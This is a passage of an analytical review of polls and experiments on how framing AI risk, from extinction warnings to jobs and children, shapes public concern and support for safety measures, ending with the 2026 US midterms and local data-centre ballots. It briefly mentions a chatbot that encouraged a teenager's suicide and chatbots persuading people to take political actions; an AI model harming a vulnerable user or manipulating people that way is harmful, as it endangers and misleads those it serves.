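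The study by Clearer Thinking, which Travis M. describes in *Study Report*, found that extra text had much less effect. In October 2025, 403 Americans rated their concern about 16 possible problems with AI from 0 ("not at all concerned") to 4 ("extremely concerned"). About half read a one-sentence definition of each problem. The rest also read a longer description with examples. The one for superintelligence ended by mentioning the possible extinction of all life on Earth.

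People who read the longer descriptions were 0.14 points more concerned on average, but this difference was not statistically significant. Travis M. concludes that extra detail made no difference, which is too strong for a study of this size. A quarter of participants averaged below about 2 and half below 2.63, which suggests a margin of error of nearly 0.2 points, so the true effect could be zero or an increase of about 0.3.

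The kind of detail in a story may matter more than the amount. In an experiment described in *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, every story about harm from AI raised concern, but participants found stories about identifiable victims more vivid than stories about statistics, and those stories raised concern more. This challenges the claim that extinction is the more compelling risk, because newspapers can print the name and photograph of a teenager who died after confiding in a chatbot, while the only victims of extinction by AI so far are fictional.

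Superintelligence came 13th of the 16 concerns in the Clearer Thinking study. Misinformation came first, followed by scams, authoritarian control and job losses. Bias and discrimination, which the critics often cite as a neglected harm, came tenth. The scores in the middle of the list are close enough that their exact order could be due to chance, but superintelligence doesn't seem to have drawn people's attention away from bias.

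People who were more concerned about any one of the 16 problems also tended to be more concerned about each of the others, with an average correlation of 0.48. If everyone had the same fixed amount of worry to divide up, the average correlation would have been negative. This doesn't quite refute the idea of a finite pool of worry, because anxious people may have bigger pools than calm people. An anxious person could worry less about one problem to make room for another and still score higher than a calm person on both.

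Participants saw the problems in random order, so the data could provide a better test. If worry about superintelligence crowds out other worries, people who read about it first should have rated job losses lower than people who read about it last. Travis M. doesn't report that comparison.

### Legislators, funders and newsrooms

Many critics are more concerned about institutions than about ordinary readers. A citizen can worry about extinction and deepfakes at once, but a parliamentary committee that spends a day on one has a day less for the other. A grant-maker with a fixed budget and an editor with one front page face the same choice.

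In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) accuses AI executives of responding to evidence of harm by talking about future catastrophe, much as tobacco companies used to respond by asking for more research. In this account, such talk makes present harms look small and makes the companies look like the only people able to control their inventions. Kayser-Bril, who works for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, notes that a European Commission document from 2021 didn't include the collapse of society among AI's risks. In September 2023 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the extinction statement and praised the companies' voluntary rules. A few months later, Kayser-Bril writes, she pushed to weaken much of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI.

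That sequence of events fits the accusation, but it has other explanations. ChatGPT came out between 2021 and 2023, and it might have made politicians both more worried about catastrophe and more anxious not to drive the industry out of Europe. Kayser-Bril offers no direct evidence of what the companies intended, and thinks they more likely noticed how well the story worked than agreed on a plan.

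*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) breaks the institutional argument into two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets executives dominate the policy debate while they argue for self-regulation, keeps public discussion on future risks, and turns legislators' attention to future systems. The second is that these effects distract from real harms today. If both are true, talk of existential risk distracts from those harms.

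Uuk and his co-authors find the argument's premises poorly supported. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the fear. More investment could also pay for work on present harms. In response to the claim that executives dominate the debate, they point out that many academics and others with no stake in the companies also signed the extinction statement. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, so the paper doesn't come from a neutral party, but its points hold up regardless.

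One of the largest AI companies has argued against talk of extinction, which is odd if such talk benefits AI companies, as the critics claim. Swoboda and colleagues also quote Nick Clegg, then head of global affairs at Meta, who wanted attention on current problems and was sceptical of "futuristic" predictions. Clegg may have been right, or Meta may have expected rules about catastrophic risk to cost it more than rules about bias.

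According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a House of Lords committee called apocalyptic fears exaggerated, though it didn't rule out a catastrophe. It warned that these fears must not distract policymakers from cyber attacks, disinformation and child abuse material.

The forum post *Attention on existential risk from AI likely hasn't distracted from current harms from AI* looked for signs of distraction in new policies, web searches, the followings of people who campaign on current harms, funding and the history of environmentalism. It concluded that such distraction was unlikely, though none of this evidence is conclusive. Interest in every aspect of AI grew after ChatGPT, so money and attention for work on bias could have increased and still be less than they would have been without warnings of extinction.

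In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a September 2026 review, Freire, Nahon and colleagues accept Hoes and Gilardi's results as evidence about individuals but leave open what happens to political agendas, funding and regulators' attention. A better test would compare institutions that were similar before 2023, some of which then heard more about extinction than others.

Hoes and Gilardi compared people who read about extinction with people who read no headlines. But an editor who prints a story about extinction may be leaving out one about a present harm, such as a wrongful arrest. To measure that loss, researchers would have to count the stories that extinction coverage replaced and compare people who read each kind. Newsrooms might be the easiest place to start, because their output is public.

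## Which framings raise support for which safety measures

Some safety measures are so popular that better wording can't add much support. In September 2026 the Quinnipiac University Poll asked Americans about requiring companies that develop AI to meet independent safety standards, "even if it slows down AI development". 86% were in favour and 9% opposed, so better wording could win over at most another 14%. Framing could matter more for measures that divide people, such as a pause.

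### Support in autumn 2026

Given four options for the pace of AI development, 30% of respondents in the same poll wanted American AI companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News also polled that month and reported that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

In a late-September survey of 2,140 adults from a probability sample, 64% said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly (AP-NORC, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026).

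More people wanted to slow or stop AI in Quinnipiac's poll (77%) than called its development too fast in AP-NORC's. Quinnipiac's first answer option included a reason for stopping, which may have attracted people who didn't object to the speed itself. Quinnipiac's release also begins with the questions about human survival. If the interviews followed that order, people already had extinction in mind when they chose.

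About eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC survey said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. According to Ortutay and Sanders, about half said this about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China. People rated each priority separately and could call all four very important, so these answers don't show what they would give up.

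Democrats and Republicans disagree much more about the pace of AI development than about human control of AI. Among Democrats, 76% say AI is developing too fast, compared with 54% of Republicans, but similar shares of both parties want the government to prioritise human control. Republicans who say the pace is too fast are disagreeing with President Trump, but they can support human control without disagreeing with him.

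### Costs and answer options

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast, so for them the phrase "even if it slows down AI development" describes an extra benefit, though Quinnipiac presumably meant it as a drawback. A harder test of support would mention losing something people want, such as new medicines or a lead over China.

In a Fox News poll, eight in ten registered voters preferred a careful approach to AI development that manages the risks, while two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). We can't tell how many people the competition argument persuaded, because no group answered a version without it.

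*AI Safety Toplines* (2025), by the American campaign group Demand Progress, reports less support than Quinnipiac's poll, even though its question mentions no drawbacks. Of 2,000 adults, 76% would require companies to prove their systems safe before release, 12% would not, and 12% were unsure. Among people who took a side, support is 86% in this poll and 91% in Quinnipiac's, so the gap narrows from 10 points to 5. Proving that a system is safe is also a tougher requirement than meeting a standard.

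Offering "not sure" as an answer has surprisingly little effect on the share of people who say AI is advancing too quickly. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found that share to be 63% in February, almost the same as in AP-NORC's survey. Another 19% said the pace was about right, 2% said it was too slow and 16% weren't sure. If opinion didn't change between February and September, most of those who weren't sure would otherwise have called the pace about right or too slow.

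*AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports that in 2023, 49% of Americans thought AI development was too fast and 19% were uncertain. In 2026, Pew found that 63% thought so, with a similar share undecided. The surveys used different samples and wording, but 14 points is a large increase to attribute to those differences alone.

Adding detail to a question can raise support for one side without lowering support for the other. When the AI Policy Institute asked in 2023 whether to slow down or speed up AI development, 72% wanted to slow it down and 8% wanted to speed it up. In a more detailed version of the question, support for slowing down stayed at 72%, but support for speeding up rose to 15%. The increase seems to have come from the undecided.

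The answer options matter most for a pause. The Future of Life Institute (2025), the group behind the 2023 pause letter, found that just under two-thirds of Americans favoured an immediate pause until safety is proven. A year later, only 30% chose a very similar option in Quinnipiac's poll. Fear of extinction was probably rising that year, so opinion is unlikely to have moved that far against a pause.

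The Future of Life Institute's respondents, however, didn't have to choose between a pause and a slowdown. Nearly three-quarters of them supported slow, heavily regulated development, so at least a third must have supported both. Quinnipiac's respondents could pick only one, and many people who would accept a pause apparently prefer something milder. Bullock and colleagues asked about slowing AI and banning advanced AI in separate questions because a single-answer question would have hidden people's mixed preferences. A campaigner who says that most Americans support a pause and an opponent who says that most don't want to stop can both cite an accurate poll.

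The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) describes a June survey that asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between pairs of policies. Mandatory safety and security standards won every pairing they appeared in, and having no regulation always lost. Overriding state AI laws was the least popular proposal in the survey.

Support was even higher for the same survey's statements about control. In that survey, 86% supported a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems, and 82% agreed that companies shouldn't build AI smarter than humans until they can show that it can be controlled. The AI Policy Institute asked people to agree or disagree with these statements, a format that tends to inflate support, so the pairings are better evidence.

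A sympathetic example can change what a poll about state laws measures. According to Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026), a collection of polls by a campaign group, 81% of likely voters agreed that Congress shouldn't stop states from enforcing their own laws on children's safety and privacy online. Few people want to oppose protecting children, so this result is weak evidence of whether voters care who writes the rules for testing advanced models.

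### A frightening article and a hopeful one

Comparisons between polls can only suggest why support differs. Johanna Roniger tested the effect of framing directly in an experiment for her master's dissertation at Oxford. She randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles about existential risk from AI.

All three articles said that AI was advancing quickly and might cause a catastrophe if someone misused it or it got out of control. The frightening article described only the risks. The hopeful one emphasised promising work on reducing them, and the third moved from fear to hope. Everyone then rated the risk and said whether they supported the six-month pause and the federal agency modelled on the FDA, both from Rethink Priorities' 2023 poll.

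The frightening article raised people's estimates of the risk most. Among its readers, 9% called the risk "extremely high", compared with 2% of the control group. If the four groups were of equal size, the margin of error for that difference is under 4 points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

It also raised support for the pause the most. Support was higher among people who said they had felt afraid while reading and lower among those who had felt hopeful. This makes sense, because someone who has just read that researchers are making progress on the dangers has less reason to want a six-month pause.

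Readers of each of the three articles, however, supported the federal agency more than the control group did. Average support was highest among readers of the hopeful article, but the differences between the articles weren't statistically significant. An automatic summary beneath Roniger's forum post omits the lack of significance and says that the hopeful appeal creates greater support for regulation. The experiment was too small to show whether it does. With about 300 people in each group and roughly 70% support, a gap of up to 7 points between two articles could be due to chance.

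People who felt more afraid were more supportive of the agency, whichever article they had read. The hopeful article caused less fear, but Roniger's analysis suggests it made up for this by being more believable and by convincing people that regulation would work. Its effect doesn't seem to have come from hope itself.

That explanation is less certain than the finding that the articles raised support. Roniger assigned the articles at random, but not the beliefs people formed while reading them. Someone who already wanted an agency would probably also say that it would be effective. In a better test, everyone would get the same description of the danger, and then only half would learn that similar agencies have worked in other industries.

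A commenter from the Existential Risk Observatory pointed out that the study used one article for each emotion, so any other difference between the articles could also have produced the results. Roniger asks readers to be cautious because she tested many things without firm hypotheses and had only a summer to do it.

### Whether people think a measure would work

If perceived efficacy matters as much as Roniger suspects, doubts about the government will make it harder for American campaigners to build support for AI regulation. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports that 63% of registered voters lack faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly, a figure that has hardly changed since 2023.

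However, the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* reports that 65% of respondents thought in early 2026 that the government had done too little to regulate AI. If the two samples were alike, at least 28% of the public must want the government to do more while doubting that it can do it well.

*Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) found that one of the best predictors of support for legal requirements was whether people thought the European Union's current rules were adequate. Political views mattered largely through that judgement. The study is correlational, and believing that the present rules are too weak is different from believing that new rules would work. But it suggests that people can support a law because they think the current rules are inadequate, without having much confidence in whoever would strengthen them.

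The word "independent" may also have raised support in Quinnipiac's poll. Americans distrust the leaders of AI companies and doubt the government, and a standard set by neither avoids both objections. The Future of Life Institute found that people prefer scientific organisations and government regulators to technology companies for deciding how advanced AI develops. A simple experiment could test the word's effect by replacing "independent safety standards" with "federal safety standards" for half of its participants.

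Efficacy can also mean a person's belief that they personally can make a difference. The truck driver in Ortutay and Sanders's story mainly feared for his job, but he also brought up *The Terminator* and then said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". In Cave and colleagues' earlier survey, most of the British respondents felt similarly powerless.

### News about electricity

A 2025 experiment on AI and the environment shows that a text can change beliefs about a problem much more easily than support for a remedy. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) gave some Americans bad news about AI's energy use, gave others good news, and gave a control group nothing. They analysed answers from 2,142 people recruited through Prolific.

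The bad news was that putting AI into every Google search would use as much electricity as Ireland does. The good news was that AI could cut energy use in American buildings by about 8% by 2050, and by much more if combined with other policies. Half of each group read that the information came from a scientist and half that it came from the news, but the source made little difference.

People then answered on scales from −100 to 100. The table shows how each kind of news changed the average answer compared with the control group.

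| What people rated | Bad news | Good news |
|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on the environment | −29.4 | +20.5 |
| AI's effect on humanity | −10.5 | +1.8 |
| Stricter environmental rules for AI companies | +5.4 | −4.2 |
| Subsidies for AI-controlled heating and cooling | −6.3 | +15.4 |

The bad news gave people a much worse view of AI's effect on the environment but made them only a little more supportive of rules about it. This may be partly because support was already fairly high, averaging about 42 in the control group.

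Even the small changes in support for regulation are uncertain. The abstract reports that good news lowered support, but the p-value for that effect is 0.069, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The p-value for the effect of bad news is 0.027, which is below the threshold. Both come from one-sided tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction. These tests are legitimate here because Brodeur and colleagues registered their predictions in advance. The more common two-sided tests would double both p-values, and neither effect would be statistically significant.

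The good news had a far larger effect on support for subsidies. Brodeur and colleagues suggest this is because the text was about saving energy in buildings, which is what the subsidized technology does, while the bad news was about AI in general. This fits Entman's point that a frame includes a remedy. It also fits Roniger's results, since a pause is an obvious response to an article that offers no other remedy.

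If that's right, a text's effect depends on more than whether it evokes fear or hope. It would most increase support for the measure that most plainly solves the problem it describes. A story about a chatbot that encouraged a teenager's suicide, for example, might increase support for age limits but not for a cap on computing power. Two experiments aren't enough to establish this, and neither was designed to test it.

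### Safety or innovation in seven countries

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) varied the policies themselves. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States, using online panels with quotas for age, gender and education.

The researchers used a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between two proposals whose features vary at random. Each proposal aimed either to protect people from AI harms or to promote innovation, was written by either governments or technology firms, and applied either nationally or internationally. Each participant made nine choices, three each about AI at work, in policing and in war. Because the features varied independently, the researchers could estimate how much each one affected the choice.

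Proposals aimed at safety were 12 percentage points more likely to win than proposals aimed at innovation. The other two features had effects about a quarter as large, with people slightly preferring governments to firms and international rules to national ones.

The 12-point difference understates how often people chose safety over innovation, because in about 43% of the choices both proposals had the same aim, so the aim couldn't affect the result. When the aims differed, people chose the safety proposal about 61% of the time and the innovation proposal about 39%.

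That preference is clear, but weaker than in a Fox News poll, where eight in ten American voters preferred careful development. In the conjoint experiment, people also had to consider who made the rules and where they applied, and some respondents weren't paying attention, which pulls every result towards an even split. Respondents had also just read about AI's benefits and risks, so the experiment is a fairer test of the preference than most polls.

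The preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States, and modest in India. In China it was too weak to distinguish from chance. Other preferences varied even more:

| Country | Governments or firms | National or international |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Firms, slightly | International |
| China | Governments | National |
| Germany | Governments | International |
| India | No clear preference | International |
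| South Africa | No clear preference | International |
| United Kingdom | Governments | International |
| United States | Governments | No clear preference |

People in the two countries that lead in AI were the only ones who didn't favour international rules. This is awkward for supporters of an international agreement to slow AI, which would need both countries. However, even the less popular designs scored above the midpoint when people rated them separately.

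People who saw AI as risky, unpredictable or likely to affect them personally had a stronger preference for safety. This is consistent with fear raising support for safety measures, but Lundgren and Tallberg didn't experimentally vary people's fear, so cautious people may both fear AI more and like safety rules more.

The experiment also gives little evidence about whether people would still choose safety if it meant higher prices or fewer jobs. "People's safety" sounds good to almost everyone, and no proposal mentioned these drawbacks. The proposals didn't name specific measures either, so a person who chose safety nine times might still reject a pause.

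### Choosing the most compelling message

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* tested 18 short messages with 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025 to find out which ones campaigners should use. Three messages covered each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk.

Each person answered 15 questions. In each question, they saw four of the messages and picked the one most likely and the one least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. This method, called maximum difference scaling, prevents people from giving every message a high score.

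Suppose 100 people each see the same four messages once. One simple score for each message is the number of people who picked it as most compelling minus the number who picked it as least compelling, all divided by 100, the number of times it appeared.

| Message about | Most compelling | Least compelling | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 40 | 10 | +0.30 |
| Children | 30 | 15 | +0.15 |
| Weapons | 20 | 25 | −0.05 |
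| Extinction | 10 | 50 | −0.40 |

The scores always add up to zero because every "most" comes with a "least". The table would look the same whether all 100 people would sign a petition after reading any one of these messages or none of them would ever sign anything. A score of −0.40 means that people found the message less compelling than the others, but sending it could still be much better than sending no message at all.

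A score may also not show that an audience is divided. A message scores zero if 45 people pick it as the most compelling and 45 as the least, but also if nobody picks it as either. The divisive message is much more useful to a campaign that needs a few thousand committed volunteers.

In the real test, messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by messages about children. Messages about weapons did moderately well. Those about inequality, mental health and existential risk were more often among the least compelling, with existential risk ranking last.

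The abstract says existential risk did worst "across all demographics", which overstates the results. Among people aged 18 to 24 it came fourth out of six, and in some other groups it was second to last. Responses to other messages also varied by age. For example, people aged 25 to 34 responded most to messages about inequality, while those over 65 with adult children responded especially strongly to messages about jobs and children.

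Each message appeared about 3,500 times, so the scores for individual messages should be fairly precise. The theme scores are less reliable because each depends on only three sentences, and a different writer might have written better ones about extinction or worse ones about jobs. One message about an AI therapist did so badly that it pulled the mental health theme's average down from about zero.

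Participants in the focus groups cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics. They often thought it was their own responsibility to retrain or protect their position. A message about jobs could therefore be the most compelling on the list and still lead people to retrain rather than protest.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* attributes the poor performance of extinction messages partly to people's reluctance to think about death, which makes them dismiss reminders of it. The paper acknowledges that it hasn't tested this explanation for AI. Roniger's results are some evidence against it, because readers of her frightening article were slightly more inclined than the control group to seek out information about the risks and to talk about them.

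The two studies' findings are compatible. Roniger compared a message about catastrophe with no message, while the later test compared such a message with ones about jobs and children. An appeal based on extinction could raise support for a pause and still be less compelling than one based on children.

The paper was written by staff at the campaign agency Blue State, the think tank Centre for Future Generations and the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI. They have a professional interest in finding messages that work, which gives them reason to test carefully but also to want a clear answer. They argue that public anger about everyday harms could lead to testing, audits, liability rules and transparency requirements that would also reduce catastrophic risks. That is possible, but they acknowledge that campaigns based on this anger could instead end with parental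 controls for chatbots. Their test doesn't show which outcome is more likely, because they didn't measure support for any policy.

Hoes and Gilardi did not find that messages about extinction distract readers from present harms, so campaigners don't need to choose one theme for that reason. They may still have to choose if space is limited, as in a leaflet.

### Personal stories and real actions

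People might be more likely to support measures against a distant danger if they felt as though it had happened to them. *The As-If Machine* (2026) tested this with an AI system that helped people write stories about their own lives under different policies. The experiments covered science funding (1,007 people) and satellite cybersecurity (894 people), so they are only indirect evidence about AI risk.

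Writing a personal story made the danger feel closer than reading a text by an expert did, by 0.36 standard deviations in one experiment and 0.38 in the other. The effects on policy attitudes differed much more, at 0.16 standard deviations for science funding and 0.54 for satellites. When the story writers were compared with a group that wrote about something unrelated, the effect on attitudes to science funding was too small to distinguish from chance.

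Feeling that a danger is close therefore doesn't reliably lead people to support a policy against it. Framings based on people's experience of AI may not raise support where extinction warnings failed to. They may well make AI feel more relevant, but someone who feels personally threatened still has to believe the policy would work.

Even a measurable change in support may not lead anyone to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, with 14,779 participants, in which chatbots tried to persuade people. The chatbots got people to sign real petitions and give money to charity, but there was no evidence that persuasion with a larger effect on attitudes also had a larger effect on behaviour.

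This is a problem for every message test described here. The studies by Roniger and by Brodeur and colleagues measured opinions and intentions, and the October 2025 test asked people to predict which message would make them act. If the findings of Hackenburg and colleagues carry over to written messages about AI, the message that raises support most in a survey might not be the one that gets the most petition signatures. Researchers could test this by ending the survey with a real petition and counting signatures.

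### Arguments that experiments have missed

In a real debate, people also hear opposing arguments, such as the need to race China. No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested whether that argument reduces support for standards, a slowdown or a pause. The closest is Zhang and Dafoe's experiment from 2018, in which an argument for staying ahead of China had no reliable effect on support for military investment or for cooperation with China. That was before most people had used a chatbot and before a president had made the argument.

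People in Horowitz's experiment became more willing to accept autonomous weapons that would protect soldiers, which suggests that opposing arguments can change people's views. Opponents of AI safety measures could make a similarly concrete argument, such as that a pause would delay a cancer treatment.

There also appears to be no published test of how framing affects support for liability for AI companies, licences for developers or a ban on superintelligence. The agency in Roniger's experiment comes closest to licensing, because the FDA has to approve medicines before companies can sell them. But she asked about the agency in general, not about the power to refuse permission.

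In the most useful experiment, researchers would describe the same danger to all participants and randomly assign each to read an argument for a safety measure, an argument against it, both or neither. They would then ask about support for several measures separately, and ask again a month later. Until someone runs this experiment, the evidence for most combinations of framing and measure is thin or missing.

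| Safety measure | Framing tested | Effect on support | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-month pause | Frightening, hopeful or mixed article about catastrophe | Frightening article raised it most | Weak: one student experiment by Roniger |
| Federal agency modelled on the FDA | The same three articles | All raised it, with no clear difference between them | Fair that an article helps, weak on which helps most |
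| Environmental rules for AI companies | Bad news about electricity use | Small rise | Fair: large sample but borderline result in Brodeur and colleagues |
| Environmental rules for AI companies | Good news about energy savings | No clear change | Fair: same experiment |
| Cooperation with China on AI | Warning of a catastrophic arms race | No clear change | Fair but old: Zhang and Dafoe, 2018 |
| Ban on autonomous weapons | The name "killer robots" | No clear change | Fair but old: Carpenter, 2013 |
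| Independent safety standards | None found | Untested | Polls only |
| Slower development | None found | Untested | Polls only |
| Required off switch | None found | Untested | Polls only |
| Ban on superintelligence | None found | Untested | Polls only |
| Liability for AI companies | None found | Untested | None |
| Licences for developers | None found | Untested | None |
| Any of these measures | Threats to jobs or children | Untested | Only a ranking of messages, in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* |
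| Standards, a slowdown or a pause | Argument about racing China | Untested | Polls only |

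## Did fear of AI change votes in 2026?

In a Quinnipiac poll, 86% of Americans favoured independent safety standards for AI, but a senator who votes against them may not lose any supporters. Supporters who want the standards but care more about prices and immigration will probably forgive the vote, if they hear about it. Support in a poll affects politics mainly when people would switch candidates over the issue or turn out because of it. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* notes that elites and institutions have more influence than the public over policy on issues that few people rank highly.

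In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries: the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment, yet 57% were concerned about what AI would do to jobs. Many people seem to see AI as one of several things making their lives less secure, and when a pollster asks them to rank problems, they choose unemployment.

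AI ranked much higher in a later survey. GZERO Media (2026) reports that the research firm Public First polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, and just over a third put AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration. Concern may have grown in the year between the surveys, but their methods also differed. Public First included countries such as India and Nigeria, let people name several concerns and asked about the future.

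### How American voters ranked AI

Shortly before the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) collected polls on how much AI mattered to voters. *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) compared other polls from around election day. The table combines their figures.

| Poll | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York Times/Siena | AI or data centres as the most important issue for their vote, in their own words | under 0.5% |
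| Reuters/Ipsos | AI as the country's most important problem | 3% |
| TrueDot | Data centres as the most important of 15 issues for their vote | 3% |
| AP Voter Poll | AI data centres "crucial" to their vote | about 25% |
| NBC News exit poll | AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote | 56% |

The first three polls asked people to choose one issue, while the last two let them call every issue crucial. In the NBC exit poll, 90% said government corruption was a crucial or major factor and 89% said the same about the cost of living, which makes 56% less impressive. The AP figure is more striking because about a third of voters in that poll called the Iran war crucial, not many more than said so of data centres (Mesa, 2026, *How Republicans got swept away by the blue tsunami in six charts*).

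Exit polls may also exaggerate an issue's influence by asking how much it mattered without first asking whether it did. In a survey that OpenAI paid for, TrueDot randomly split 1,952 registered voters into two halves. It asked one half how much candidates' positions on data centres influenced their vote, and 57% said "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and only 33% said they had. The 24-point gap is well outside its margin of error of about 4 points. OpenAI depends on data centres and has an interest in the lower figure, but the experiment is still a good reason not to read NBC's 56% as the share of people whose vote depended on AI.

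### What the campaigns said

AI was a common topic in the campaign. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) quotes an analysis that found Democrats in more than 130 federal and governors' races had aired advertisements against technology companies or data centres. Hashim and colleagues report that technology and AI ranked sixth among Democratic advertising topics by spending, ahead of crime. Some Republicans used the subject too. A group backed by President Trump attacked Democrats for their links to data centres, and Florida's attorney general advertised his lawsuit against OpenAI.

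Much of this was about electricity, tax breaks and the power of technology companies, though a few campaigns talked about AI itself. One advertisement in Montana showed the safety researcher Paul Christiano warning that AI might cause human extinction. The Michigan Senate candidate Abdul El-Sayed called AI the most important issue of the election and wanted a federal AI agency and a ban on superintelligence (Curi 2026, *Three questions that will define AI's political power*). El-Sayed, who won, tied the issue to jobs and affordability, an approach roughly in line with the results of Seismic's message test.

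Curi reports that the two biggest AI campaign networks together spent more than $50 million in nearly 50 races, but that their television and online advertisements largely left out AI. One network, Leading the Future, opposes most state regulation of AI and has money from the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman. The other, Public First's network (no relation to the polling firm), wants binding safety rules, and Anthropic gave $40 million to its nonprofit arm. Both networks presumably expected other topics to win more votes.

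### The votes on data centres

On the same day, voters in ten states decided dozens of local measures on data centres. *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026) takes its figures from a count by CNBC. Lundry, who built a tracker of the measures, counted 47, and the side favouring restrictions won 46 of them. In both counts, 21 of the measures were in Ohio.

| Kind of measure in Lundry's count | Number | Average vote for restriction |
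|---|---|---|
| Advisory vote on whether to allow data centres | 10 | 81% |
| Vote on a specific project | 6 | 79% |
| Ban on data centres of any size | 4 | 78% |
| Moratorium or pause | 7 | 74% |
| Ban above a certain size or power use | 14 | 71% |
| General planning rule that doesn't mention data centres | 5 | 51% |
| Financial conditions on a large data centre seeking a tax break | 1 | 87% |

In Piqua, Ohio, residents removed the mayor and two city commissioners who had backed a data centre for Meta. Edgewater, Florida, wrote a ban into its city charter. In Wilmington, Ohio, about 80% voted to overturn the rezoning of the land, even though the developer's deal had reportedly collapsed over the summer.

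These places weren't typical of the country. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) reports that more than half of the measures began with citizens' petitions. People organise petitions where opposition is already strong. The measures also drew only about 260,000 votes. But the results are close to national opinion, since 76% of voters in NBC's exit poll opposed a data centre in their own community.

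Opponents of data centres talked most about electricity bills. Mahoney quotes Jamil Davis, an organiser in northern Florida, who heard about utility bills and data centres at almost every door. Campaigners also warned that data centres use up water and pollute the air, and some called it environmental racism to build them near Black and Latino neighbourhoods. In TrueDot's survey, 23% of voters named higher bills as their worry about data centres, 15% named strain on the grid, 15% harms from AI and 13% water use.

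Local control mattered too. In the same survey, 28% said politicians not listening affected their vote, compared with 23% who cited the data centres themselves.

### Were people voting against AI?

Fear of AI doesn't seem to be the main reason people oppose data centres, because opposition rises when the data centres are closer to home. Lundry reports a Stockton University poll in which New Jersey voters split 40% to 40% over data centres nationally, but 52% opposed them in their own state and 65% in their own town. Fear of AI wouldn't explain much of that difference, since a model trained two states away is as dangerous as one trained nearby. The Annenberg surveys had likewise found that opposition to nearby data centres grew while opinion of AI did not worsen.

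Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* describes data centres as a "convenient proxy" for larger arguments, including anger at technology billionaires. That is plausible, and someone who distrusts AI companies may well vote against their buildings and also want rules for their models. But the ballots covered only the buildings, and a town can ban all data centres without requiring anyone to test a model for dangerous abilities.

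The general planning rules resemble AI safety rules a little more closely, because they set up a procedure instead of banning something, and they were much less popular. Restrictions lost only in Harwood, North Dakota, where about 75% of voters rejected a rule requiring an independent review and a public hearing before large industrial projects could be approved. Support was far below the 86% who favour independent standards for AI, but only 430 people voted, and the rule covered all kinds of industry.

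Lundry attributes part of the difference to the words on the ballot. Restrictions averaged 76% where the text included "data center" and 64% in the nine measures where it didn't. But five of those nine were the planning rules. Lundry's averages imply that the other four averaged about 80%, so the kind of measure seems to have mattered more than the words.

Limits on data centres could slow AI development, even though many of the people who voted for them were thinking about their electricity bills. Stanciuc reports an estimate by the bank Goldman Sachs that states likely to restrict data centres hold about 45% of planned American capacity. But companies could build elsewhere.

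### Whether AI changed the results

Concern about data centres affects an election result only if it changes how people vote. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most Republicans opposed a data centre in their area but voted mainly for Republican candidates. Most opponents of data centres voted for Democrats, but Democrats were already more opposed to them, so this doesn't show that the issue changed anyone's vote.

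In Ohio's Senate race, the Democrat Sherrod Brown beat the Republican Jon Husted by about five points after running advertisements that called Husted "the face of data centers in Ohio". Each voter who switches sides changes the margin by two votes, so data centres could have decided the race only if they led about 2.5% of voters to switch to Brown. In TrueDot's national survey, 3% called data centres their most important issue. If Ohio was similar, about five in six of those people would otherwise have had to be Husted supporters, which is hard to believe. Ohio probably wasn't similar, given its 21 local votes, and people can switch over an issue that isn't their first concern. Still, data centres are unlikely to have decided this race on their own. They could have decided a race won by half a point if only 0.25% of voters had switched because of them.

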